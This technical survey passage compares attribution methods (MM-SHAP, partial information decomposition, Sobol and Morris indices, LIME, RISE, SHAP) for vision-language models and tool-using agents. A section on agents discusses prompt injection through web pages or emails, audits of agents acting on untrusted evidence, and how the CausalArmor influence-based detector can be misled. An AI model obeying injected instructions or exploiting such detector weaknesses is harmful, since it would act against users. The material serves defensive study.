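MM-SHAP uses Shapley's rule to divide a single answer between image and text. It gives every text token and every patch of the image a value for its average effect on the answer's probability, then adds up the absolute values for each modality:

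text share = (sum of |φ| over text tokens) / (sum of |φ| over all tokens and patches)

where φ is the Shapley value of a token or patch. For answers of several tokens, the method first averages the values over the tokens of the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied it to four models with seven billion parameters each. On 100 questions from VQA, the text shares were 85%, 87%, 89% and 97%. When the models explained their answers, the image's share rose by between 1 and 30 percentage points.

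Even a model that reads images perfectly might have a high text share, because the question defines the task. Deleting words from "What colour is the bus?" can leave a model without a task. These figures therefore don't prove that the models hardly use the image.

A modality's share also depends on the size of its pieces, because the measure adds up the absolute values of their effects. Suppose one half of an image raises the probability of the answer by 0.4, the other half lowers it by 0.3, and the question, treated as one piece, raises it by 0.3. The image's share is 0.7 / 1.0 = 70%. If the analyst treats the whole image as one piece with a net effect of 0.1, its share is only 25%. Parcalabescu and Frank keep the numbers of text tokens and patches similar to make the comparison fairer, but effects within one modality can still cancel when its pieces are larger.

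A total for each modality also can't show how image and text combine. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) captures some of this interaction by assigning values to pairs of tokens as well as to single tokens.

In *What are You Looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler leave-one-out method on models that diagnose lung disease from a chest X-ray and a written report. They masked one image patch or word at a time and added up the changes in the output for each modality. They trained four architectures on the same data, and the image's share ranged from 0.02 to 0.59. The two models at these extremes were almost equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.904 and 0.892. A different model reached 0.941 using the report alone, so a network could do well while learning very little from the X-ray.

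### Information instead of variance

Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that two inputs give about an output. The total is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing both inputs reduces uncertainty about the output. PID divides it into four parts:

I(image, text; answer) = R + U_image + U_text + S

R is redundant information, which either input provides on its own. Each U term is unique information, which only one of the inputs provides, and S is synergy, which is available only from both inputs together. Synergy plays much the same role as the interaction in functional ANOVA, but the two methods can divide the same behaviour differently. The table uses two equally likely pictures, one with a cat and one without, and two equally likely questions. Neither picture contains an elephant.

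| Model and questions | Image, first-order | Question, first-order | Interaction | PID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect reader, "Is there a cat?" or "Is the picture free of cats?" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit of synergy |
| Perfect reader, "Is there a cat?" or "Is there an elephant?" | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 bits of synergy, 0.311 redundant |
| "Yes" to cats and "no" to elephants, whatever the picture | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit unique to the question |

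In the second row, the picture and the question are independent, but PID still measures redundant information between them about the answer. Either one alone can show that the answer is "no", since the picture may have no cat or the question may be about elephants. Functional ANOVA has no separate term for this redundancy. The third model never uses the picture, yet it would be right 75% of the time on the same questions.

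*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied PID to 26 open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The information unique to the image was consistently small. As in the three-by-three example, a picture gives little information about the answer without the question, so most of its influence appears as synergy. The small unique values therefore don't mean that the models ignored the pictures.

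Synergy was highest on MMBench and POPE, where models with more synergy lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). On the other two benchmarks, a test of hallucinations and a set of medical questions, information unique to the text made up a larger share and the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. Some model families, such as InternVL3, relied more on synergy, while others, such as Gemma 3, relied more on the text.

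The agreement with image removal is good evidence that synergy reflects use of the image, at least on the first two benchmarks. But PID requires the model's answers from each input alone, which Xiu and colleagues approximated by replacing the other input's internal representation with random noise. The results therefore depend on how each model responds to noise, and the radiograph audit showed that this can differ from its response to a missing image. PID also requires a fixed list of possible answers. Unlike Sobol indices, it doesn't require independent inputs, and it can show that a photograph and a matching caption carry the same information.

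Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly the same patterns for images and text in 20 models. They then studied models that take video, sound and a question, holding the question fixed and dividing the information between video and sound. On questions meant to require both video and sound, the information for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 59% unique to the video, 27% unique to the sound and 13% synergy. Removing the sound lowered the model's accuracy only from 62% to 58%.

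Here the information unique to the video is large, while Xiu and colleagues found little that was unique to the image. This is probably partly because of how the question is treated. If the question is one of the two inputs, the effect of combining it with the picture counts as synergy, but if the question is fixed, the same effect is attributed to the picture or video alone. In the three-by-three example, the image has a first-order index of 0 across all three questions but 1 when any one question is fixed.

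Reducing PID to a single share for each modality discards the part that matters most for image and text. In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) divided each modality's unique information by the total unique information of the two, which leaves out synergy and redundancy. Text's share on VQA was between 54% and 61% for four models, compared with the 85% to 97% that MM-SHAP gave for other models on the same dataset.

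Amit and colleagues also tested their measure on artificial outputs made from two independent random numbers. The measure gave each input about 50%, whether the output was their sum or their product. The Sobol first-order indices are 0.5 each for the sum, with no interaction, but 0 each for the product, where the interaction's share is 1.

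## Measuring instructions against tool results in agents

An agent's instruction affects which tools the agent calls and what they return, whereas a question about a photograph doesn't change the photograph. If a user asks about the weather in Oslo instead of Rome, the weather tool returns a different forecast. Anyone comparing the influence of the instruction with that of the tool result therefore has to decide whether to attribute the effects that the instruction has through the tool to the instruction or to the tool result.

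### Frozen steps and full reruns

In a frozen-step analysis, the analyst stops the agent just before one decision, changes parts of the text it is about to read and records its next action. The instruction and the tool result are separate pieces of that text, so the analyst can pair any instruction with any result.

In a full rerun, the analyst changes the instruction or the environment (the files, web pages and databases that the tools read), and the agent does the whole task again. The analyst no longer chooses the tool result, because the instruction, the environment and the agent's calls determine it.

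In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) models an agent's run as a chain of steps. At each step, the agent reads everything so far and samples an action from the model's probabilities, and the environment returns a result. The method can intervene at any step, for example by replacing a tool result or editing the context. The agent then makes all its later decisions again. A frozen-step analysis makes the same kind of change but stops after the next action.

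The two analyses measure different causal effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that editing what an agent has read while holding the world fixed measures a direct effect. Measuring the total effect requires going back to a point before the event.

The edited text can also conflict with the state of the agent's environment. For example, deleting a coding agent's mistake from its history doesn't repair the file it broke. The state of the files can greatly affect how well an agent performs. In ChainSWE, a benchmark cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier fixes.

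### An agent that copies the tool result

Suppose a user tells an agent which day a parcel will be sent and asks when it will arrive. A courier's tool adds the transit time and returns the arrival day, which the agent copies into its answer. Let I be the sending day, E the transit time, T the tool result and Y the answer:

T = I + E
Y = T

The sending day and the transit time are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

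In a frozen-step analysis, the analyst pairs sending days with tool results at random. The answer always equals the tool result, so the tool result has an index of 1 and the instruction has 0. In a rerun, the analyst varies the sending day and the transit times that the tool looks up. The answer is then I + E, with a variance of 2, and the instruction and the environment each have an index of 0.5. Neither analysis has any interaction, so each first-order index equals the corresponding total index.

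Both results are correct. The agent doesn't look at the sending day again when it writes its answer, but the sending day still accounts for half of the variation in what the user reads.

Now suppose the user asks how many days the parcel will take, and the agent subtracts the sending day from the arrival day. The answer is T − I, which equals E.

| What the agent reports | Frozen step: tool result | Frozen step: instruction | Rerun: environment | Rerun: instruction |
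| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival day | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days in transit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |

(The frozen-step figures in the second row assume that the tool result keeps its variance of 2.) The instruction now has an index of 0 in the rerun, even though the agent must use the sending day to get the right answer. A zero in a rerun therefore doesn't show that the agent ignored the instruction, just as a zero in a frozen-step analysis doesn't show that the instruction had no effect on the outcome.

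The frozen step is better for security questions, because someone who tampers with a web page changes the tool result but not the instruction. A rerun is better for measuring how much users control what they get. Random pairing at a frozen step creates impossible inputs, such as a parcel that arrives before it was sent.

Recorded runs can give a hint without any new runs. In the first example, the instruction's first-order index on real pairs is 0.5, because the sending day predicts the arrival day, but its total index is 0, because the tool result already determines the answer. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) similarly uses differences between Sobol indices to distinguish a sensitive attribute's direct effect from one that passes only through another variable.

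The rerun gives the tool result no index of its own, since all the result's variation comes from the instruction and the environment. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes crediting each step with only the variation it adds. In its example, a train arrives late partly because it waited for another late train, and only the extra delay counts as its own. By this rule, the instruction gets 0.5, the tool gets 0.5 for the transit time, and the agent gets nothing for copying.

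The measured shares depend on how far back the analyst traces the chain. If the analyst leaves out the instruction, the tool's share rises to 1, because the variation that came from the instruction is now attributed to the tool. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to neural networks and relates it to Sobol indices.

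### Redoing the later steps

To save model calls, an analyst might change something early in a run and reuse the tool results recorded after that point in the original run. *The Replay Gap* (2026) shows how quickly this can go wrong, although the change it studied was a switch of models partway through the task. After an early switch, the next action differed from the recorded one in 73.9% or 76.7% of branches, depending on the direction of the switch, compared with control rates of 35.2% and 5.6%. As a result, an evaluation that replayed the old record would have judged 92–97% of the later decisions against a state that never occurred. A new instruction could easily have a similar effect, since it changes what the agent is trying to do.

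*CausalFlow* (2026) avoids this by replacing one step, keeping the earlier steps and rerunning the later ones. But rerunning adds random variation. Shah notes that redrawing one early decision also redraws all the later ones, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to affect the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* includes an operation that redraws a decision and changes nothing else. In a Sobol analysis, this operation could serve as the dummy input described earlier.

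Some of that noise affects the tool results. Yagubyan found that agents repeating a task vary details such as search queries and date formats. A different query can return different documents, so the tool result may change between runs even if the instruction and environment stay the same.

Saving the agent's environment partway through and restoring it for each run avoids repeating the earlier steps, but the saved copy may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states, using tools that failed at random and a fixed sequence of actions instead of a model. They restored each state five times, starting the random number generator from the same seed as the original run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

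The saved states didn't record how far the generator had advanced, and adding this information removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all cases, so a score based only on success would not have revealed the problem. Indices computed by comparing restored copies only with one another can still be valid for the restored runs, but they may not describe the original run.

Before rerunning an agent thousands of times, an analyst needs to replace tools that send emails or move money with harmless substitutes. *Causal Agent Replay* uses simulated tools in its demonstrations and leaves real tools with side effects out of its scope. An agent given a new instruction may also never call the tool being studied, so the analyst needs a score that can be computed for every run, such as whether the agent sent an email to a given address.

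### Changing only a statement's source

Searches found no Sobol or Morris studies of agents' input channels. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) uses both methods, but on text features in a task that involves finding names. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values by running an agent with different sets of tools, so it measures the importance of the tools, not their results. *Brittlebench* also divides variance, but not among input channels.

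The most useful data come from a July 2026 audit by Liao, Huang and colleagues, *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, which tested whether agents' actions depend on evidence that has no authority to determine them. They wrote 250 tasks and adapted another 200 from two existing benchmarks. In each task, a model chooses the next action after reading eight context factors, such as the user's current request, a trusted lookup, an old memory and an untrusted note. For example, an agent has to send a contract to Alice. A directory gives her address, but an old memory and an outside note name other recipients.

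Liao and colleagues examined the choice of tool and two of its arguments separately, which gave 1,350 targets. An old address is a possible alternative to the right recipient but not to the decision to send an email, so the same factor can conflict with one target and not another. The environment didn't run during the tests, so this is a frozen-step analysis.

The main test added one statement to the context and labelled its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external, keeping the statement's wording and position the same. Some statements supported the correct action and others competed with it. Across five open-weight models, the error rate without the added statement was 6.7%.

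| | Supporting statement | Competing statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action differed between the two labels | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Error rate when labelled trusted | 5.7% | 12.2% |
| Error rate when labelled untrusted | 6.0% | 9.5% |

The models did respond to the label. When Liao and colleagues relabelled a competing statement from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of targets went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. But an untrusted competing statement still raised the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, about half the increase from a trusted one. The models' probabilities show a similar pattern. A competing statement lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 2.08 when trusted and by 1.10 when untrusted. (Errors after a trusted competing statement are harder to interpret, because following a trusted source may be reasonable.)

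The 5.4% is an average over models with very different rates. Qwen3-4B changed its action in 0.8% of competing cases and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in 15.0%. A low rate isn't necessarily good, since a model that followed every competing statement regardless of its source would score zero.

These figures are enough to calculate Sobol indices for the label if a correct action scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a competing statement has each label half the time. Relabelling changed the score in 5.2% of cases, so the label's contribution to the variance, including interactions, is 0.052/4 = 0.013. The average error rate is 10.85%, so the total variance is 0.097 and the label's total index is 0.013/0.097 = 0.13. Its first-order index is only 0.002, because the error rates for the two labels differ by just 2.7 percentage points. The label's effect therefore depends almost entirely on the task and the model.

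All these tests included an explicit instruction about which sources could determine the action. Without it, the error rate after an untrusted competing statement rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. The indices above don't reflect this effect, because the instruction never varied.

Liao and colleagues also removed valid evidence to see whether unauthorised evidence would take its place. In one task, the user authorises two bags, but an old preference is for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags with the full context. It chose four when they removed the user's authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference. This pattern of right, wrong, then right again occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. If removing only the old preference left the answer at two, leave-one-out on the full context would have missed its influence.

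### Sobol indices from the same scores

For four of the models, Liao and colleagues also scored every target under all 256 combinations of the eight factors. The score is the sum of the log-odds of each token in the correct answer. Because the on/off design is complete and the scores have no sampling noise, the Walsh–Hadamard calculation would give exact Sobol indices for each target without another model call.

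They calculated interactions of a different kind. The Harsanyi interaction of a set B of factors is

I(B) = sum over all Z in B of (−1)^(|B| − |Z|) v(Z)

where Z runs over every subset of B, including the empty one, v(Z) is the score when only the factors in Z are present, and the vertical bars stand for the number of factors in a set. For a single factor, this is the score with that factor alone minus the score with nothing. For two factors, it is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither.

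In an invented example, an agent's inputs can include a directory entry with Alice's address and an old memory of a different one. The score for Alice's address is 0 with neither input, 4 with the directory entry alone, −4 with the memory alone and 4 with both. The memory misleads the agent when the directory entry is missing and has no effect when it is present.

| Method | Directory | Memory | Combination | Share involving the memory |
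| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsanyi interactions | 4 | −4 | 4 | 0.667 |
| Shapley interactions | 6 | −2 | 4 | 0.500 |
| Deletions from the full context | −8 | 0 | 4 | 0.333 |
| Sobol shares | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.182 |

Harsanyi interactions start from an empty context and add factors. The third method applies the same formula to deletions from the full context, where removing the memory alone changes nothing. Shapley interactions average over the possible sets of other factors present, with weights that depend on the size of each set. The last column is the sum of the absolute values of the entries that involve the memory, divided by the total for all entries. For Sobol shares, this is the memory's total index.

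The Sobol share is smallest mainly because Sobol indices square each effect, which favours the largest one. Squaring also removes the signs. Sobol indices cover the whole variance, whereas Liao and colleagues kept only the 50 strongest interactions for each target. They chose these from the 92 that involve at most three factors, out of 255 in the complete decomposition.

Unauthorised competing factors were involved in 33.3% of the Shapley interaction strength, compared with 26.2% when the labels were shuffled at random. On the audit's main measure, which divides each interaction among its factors, the excess was 2.7 percentage points. The excess disappeared near the full context (−0.4 points), so the unauthorised evidence stood out mainly when other evidence was missing.

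Sobol indices computed with each factor present half the time would have the same limitation, because the full context is only one of 256 equally weighted combinations. The analyst could reweight the scores so that each factor is present 90% of the time, which gives the full context a weight of 43%. Reporting both versions would show how much the unauthorised evidence matters in ordinary use and how much it could matter when a lookup fails.

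The total index for all unauthorised factors as a group is the sum of the shares of every set that contains at least one of them. It might be very small, because removing the unauthorised competing factors changed the score by 2.05 on average, while removing the same number of valid factors changed it by 21.57. Squaring turns this roughly tenfold difference into a hundredfold one, so the unauthorised group could have an index of about 0.01 and still determine the recipient in a few cases. An analyst concerned about those cases should also report how often the action changes.

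Longer contexts need their factors screened before the full analysis. Liao and colleagues tried selecting eight of 16 factors this way. Selecting them by their individual effects can miss factors that matter only in combination. It kept 78.6% of the unauthorised competing factors, compared with 87.8% when factors were selected by pairs.

### Influence and authority

A high index for a tool result may look like a sign of attack, since an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email. Some security tools use influence in this way. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part X of the context C supports a proposed action Y with a leave-one-out score:

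influence of X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

P is the probability the model assigns to the action. Kim and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens in the action so scores for long and short actions are comparable. They then compare the influence of each tool result with that of the user's request, and treat the result as suspicious if it has more influence.

This invented example shows what else can change the score. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent proposes the right transfer with probability 0.8. The transfer is 20 tokens long and includes her account number, which the agent finds either in the request or in a tool result.

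| Source of the account number | Probability without the request | Probability without the tool result | Influence of the request | Influence of the tool result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | 0.000001 | 0.7 | 0.680 | 0.007 |
| Tool result | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.334 | 0.564 |

In the second row, the tool result has more influence than the request, even though the agent makes the same transfer to the person the user chose. The agent can't guess the account number, so removing whichever input contains it makes the transfer very unlikely.

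In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. In each case, they moved one required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The user's permission, the value and the action stayed the same. They reconstructed the score from the published description of *CausalArmor* because the code was not available, and calculated it with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

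The score is the request's influence minus the tool's, so a lower score looks more like an attack. It fell in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. In every case, the request's influence fell and the tool's rose. In a further check, the value that had moved accounted for 99.7% of the shift with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. The fall is expected from the formula, but its size matters to anyone who uses the score to measure danger.

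To judge that size, Ahad and colleagues replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one of the same type, such as a transfer to someone else. Scores fell by an average of 0.53 for Llama and 0.46 for Gemma, meaning the action looked more like an attack, so the score contains some information about real threats. But moving the value to the tool shifted the score even further on average, by 0.65 more with Llama and 0.50 more with Gemma. This harmless move had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 of 24 with Gemma.

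Legitimate tasks often require an agent to look up a value with a tool. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 decisions from harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request had the most influence in 75.0% of the decisions where the user supplied the needed value, and in 16.7% of those where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

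Sobol indices also measure influence, so they have the same limitation. If the account number for a transfer comes from a tool, the tool result will have a frozen-step index close to 1 for that number, whether the tool returned Alice's number or an attacker's.

A rerun can sometimes separate these cases. If the analyst varies whom the user names and the tool always returns that person's actual number, the instruction has an index of 1 and the environment 0. If text on a web page can redirect the money, the environment's index rises. But it also rises when a user asks the agent to pay whatever invoices are in the inbox, because the user has then let the invoices determine who gets the money.

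The analyst therefore has to establish authority separately, using the user's request and the application's rules. Liao and colleagues did this by labelling every factor for every target before looking at the factors' influence. Even with written rules, these labels involve judgement. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the original labels 78.9% of the time.

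## Comparison with perturbation-based explanations

The leave-one-out score in *CausalArmor* is one of many methods that explain an output by removing parts of the input. *Explaining by Removing* classifies 26 of these methods by how they replace the removed parts, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. Sobol and Morris analyses require the same three choices. Methods that share the first two choices can use the same model runs and differ only in how they summarise the results.

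The earlier example with a photograph, a caption and an object detector's report shows how much the summary matters. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.30 with all three sources replaced and 0.90 with all three present. We can calculate every method's result from these two scores and those for the other six combinations, without running the model again.

### How each method scores a channel

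Leave-one-out compares the full input with the same input minus one channel:

effect of channel i = f(full input) − f(full input without i)

For d channels this takes d + 1 runs. Occlusion, the version for images, covers one region at a time with grey or black. In the example, removing the photograph lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, while removing only the caption or only the detector's report does not change it.

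LIME removes many random sets of parts and fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, to the resulting scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the weights that minimise

sum over samples z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

D(z) is the distance between the sample and the original input, so samples that keep most of the input get more weight. A smaller σ makes the explanation more local. The method also limits the number of parts in the explanation so people can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain random forests and needed around ten minutes per prediction for an image network. In one test, LIME showed that a classifier with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism.

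RISE hides random parts of an image and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that left it visible:

S(pixel) = E[f(masked image) | pixel visible]

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make masks by smoothly enlarging coarse random grids, because hiding pixels independently can change a prediction for reasons that have little to do with the image's content. When a network wrongly detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, they used their map to trace the mistake to a black sheep. RISE typically requires thousands of runs of the network, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks per image.

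SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the averaging rule behind Shapley effects to a single prediction:

φi = average over all orders of [f(channels before i, and i) − f(channels before i)]

The exact calculation needs a run for each of the 2^d combinations of the d channels. Averaging over m random orders takes at most m(d − 1) + 2 runs, since all orders share the run with no channels and the run with all of them.

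| Method | Photograph | Caption | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.188 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| RISE | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| SHAP | 0.283 | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| Morris, μ | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.506 | 0.205 | 0.105 |
| Sobol, total | 0.653 | 0.351 | 0.184 |

(The LIME row uses all eight combinations, with σ = 1 and D² equal to the number of channels removed. The Morris and Sobol rows have each channel on half the time.)

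Every method ranks the photograph first, but the scores measure different things. The SHAP values add up to 0.60, the rise in probability from 0.30 to 0.90. The first-order indices and the interaction shares together add up to 1. The RISE scores have no useful total, and a channel that the model ignored would score 0.7375, the model's mean output over all eight combinations, instead of zero.

### When either channel is enough

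Leave-one-out gave the caption and the detector's report zero because the remaining sources made up for the loss. In the extreme case, two channels are interchangeable. Suppose an agent chooses the right action if it reads either the user's instruction or a tool result. Let U and T be 1 when the instruction and the tool result are present and 0 when they are not:

Y = max(U, T)

The four combinations score 0, 1, 1 and 1, as in the earlier example of two sentences that state the same fact. When both channels are present, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives both zero.

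As in that example, each channel has a first-order index of 0.333 and the interaction accounts for the other 0.333, so each total index is 0.667.

The next table adds a memory entry that the agent ignores.

| Method | Instruction | Tool result | Ignored memory entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0 |
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
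| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Morris, μ and σ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Sobol, total | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

Only leave-one-out fails to distinguish the two useful channels from the one the agent ignores. LIME almost fails in the same way when σ is small, because it then gives nearly all the weight to the full input and inputs with one channel missing.

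The results also depend on how often the channels are present. If each is present with probability p, the average effect of adding the instruction is 1 − p, the probability that the tool result is missing. This effect is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and approaches the leave-one-out result of zero as p approaches 1. As p increases from 0.5 to 0.9, the instruction's total index rises from 0.667 to 0.909, while the variance of the score falls from 0.1875 to 0.0099. The instruction accounts for a larger share of a much smaller variance, which is another reason to report the variance next to the indices.

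In the earlier case of ten documents that all state the same fact, each document has a SHAP value of 0.1 and a total index of 0.50, but a first-order index of only 0.001, when these are computed exactly. A sample of 32 random combinations has a 97% chance of missing the only combination that scores 0, which is the one with all ten documents absent. If the sample misses it, every method based on that sample will find no effect.

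### Squared Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value is an alternative to the Shapley value that originated in the study of voting power. It is the average effect of adding channel i, with equal weight on every setting of the other channels:

βi = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × sum over sets u without i of [f(u and i) − f(u)]

If each channel is on half the time, this is exactly what the Morris method's μ estimates. With V as the variance of the score, the earlier formula for the first-order index therefore becomes

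Si = βi² / (4V)

For the photograph, βi is 0.275 and V is 0.03734, so the first-order index is 0.075625/0.14937 = 0.506, as in the first table.

RISE and LIME can also be used to measure βi, the difference between the average scores with channel i on and off. If RISE's masks keep each channel half the time, its score for channel i is the mean score plus βi/2. If LIME fits its weighted sum without distance weights or a limit on the number of terms, the weight of channel i is βi, because the channels switch on and off independently. An analyst who has run either method this way on a case can therefore calculate first-order Sobol indices from its output and the variance of the scores.

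Squaring βi discards its sign, and dividing by V discards its size. The total index can't be calculated from βi alone because it also depends on σ. The same conversion doesn't work for SHAP values, except with two channels, where they equal the Banzhaf values. With more channels, SHAP values give more weight than Banzhaf values do to settings where nearly all or nearly none of the other channels are present.

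### Sobol indices as an explanation method

In 2021, Fel and colleagues used total Sobol indices to explain single predictions of image classifiers. They divided each image into an 11 × 11 grid, darkened the regions by random amounts and used Jansen's formula to estimate an index for each region. This took 3,936 runs of the classifier per image, compared with the 8,000 they used for RISE.

The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside RISE, removes the pixels of an image in order of importance and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the explanation ranks the pixels well, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. On 2,000 images with the network ResNet50V2, total Sobol indices scored 0.121 and RISE scored 0.127. First-order indices did worse, at 0.170, which suggests that interactions between regions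 matter. The total indices still scored 0.123 with 1,968 runs, half the usual number.

For text, Fel and colleagues deleted words from film reviews and tracked the predictions of a classifier built on BERT. Simple occlusion did best, scoring 0.531 (lower is better), while the total Sobol indices scored 0.662. A signed version of the indices scored 0.598. It multiplies each index by +1 if removing that word alone lowers the classifier's score, and by −1 if removing it raises the score.

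The difference comes from how many words each method removes. The Sobol masks removed half the words on average, often including the ones that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. A word's index therefore measured its effect in a review already missing many words, whereas the test started with the whole review and deleted at most 20. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words, their method scored 0.527, about the same as occlusion.

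The signed version also has the same weakness as leave-one-out. In the example where either the instruction or the tool result is enough, removing one of them changes nothing, so the change has no sign and the signed index is zero. The sign of the Morris method's μ would be a better choice, and the on/off runs already provide it.

### What a deletion test can prove

A good result in a deletion test shows that removing the highest-ranked parts, in that order and with that replacement, lowers the score. The test can also expose a bad ranking. In the example with the instruction, the tool result and the ignored memory entry, a good ranking puts the memory entry last, so the score reaches zero after two removals. Leave-one-out assigns all three channels an importance of zero, so if the analyst breaks ties at random, the memory entry comes last only a third of the time.

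But the test uses only the order of the parts. Replacing every index by its square root would give the same result, so comparing 0.121 with 0.127 can't show whether the Sobol indices were accurate shares of variance.

The replacement can also affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of an image on a plain background for a balloon. In Fel and colleagues' deletion experiments, lower scores are better. Deleting pixels in random order scored 0.124 on the network EfficientNet, close to RISE's 0.119 and better than the 0.130 of Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal signals. On ResNet50V2, random deletion scored 0.235, better than occlusion's 0.350. Scattered grey pixels probably disrupt the whole picture at once, so a low score partly reflects how damaging the pattern of removal is.

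Methods also score better on deletion tests that resemble them. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, with ContextCite, which fits a weighted sum to random deletions. On HotpotQA questions with the model Qwen3-8B, removing the highest-ranked source had about twice the effect with AttriBoT's ranking as with ContextCite's (92.2 against 45.2). ContextCite was slightly better at predicting the effects of random deletions, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.85.

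### Interactions between words and image regions

A single score for each part of the input can't show which word goes with which region of an image. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* studies models such as CLIP, which convert an image and a caption into two vectors and measure their similarity. Its method, FIxLIP, approximates the similarity as the sum of a constant, a value for each word and image patch, and a value for each pair of them. It randomly keeps each word and patch with probability p and fits the values by minimising the average squared error over the resulting inputs. When p = 0.5, the fitted values are ordinary Banzhaf interactions.

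In one test, the researchers combined pictures of four objects into one image and named all four in the caption. An explanation scored well if it linked each word positively to its own object and negatively to the others. Random values would score 0.25, Shapley values for single words and patches scored 0.37, and FIxLIP with p = 0.5 scored 0.83.

The best p depended on how much of the input was missing. Explanations with p = 0.7 did better in the first half of a deletion test, when most of the input remained, and those with p = 0.3 did better in the second half. This agrees with the BERT result and means that an analyst studying ordinary use should keep most channels on in most runs.

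FIxLIP used about two million similarity scores per explanation, which would be impractical for most models. CLIP processes the image and the caption separately, so it only needs to process about 1,450 masked images and as many masked captions, then score every pair. Chat models process images and text together, so they would need a separate run for every pair.

### Functional ANOVA inside a language model

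Functional ANOVA can also split a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as one about a conference between January 13 and March 13, which is "the same time as between May 13 and" a date in July. They varied the three months A, B and C independently, which gave 12³ = 1,728 prompts for each of ten wordings, and split the activation φ at the last word:

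φ = mean + hA + hB + hC + hAB + hBC + hCA + hABC

Each part is a vector, but the definitions are the same as before. Their "energy fraction" for an interaction is its share of the total variance, summed over the components of the vector.

In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months, hAB, varied with the gap between them. From layer 18 on, the three-way interaction, hABC, varied with the answer. Arora and colleagues tested whether the model used these interactions by subtracting them from the activation one at a time and letting the model continue. Removing hAB lowered accuracy most at layers 15 to 17, and removing hABC lowered it sharply in later layers.

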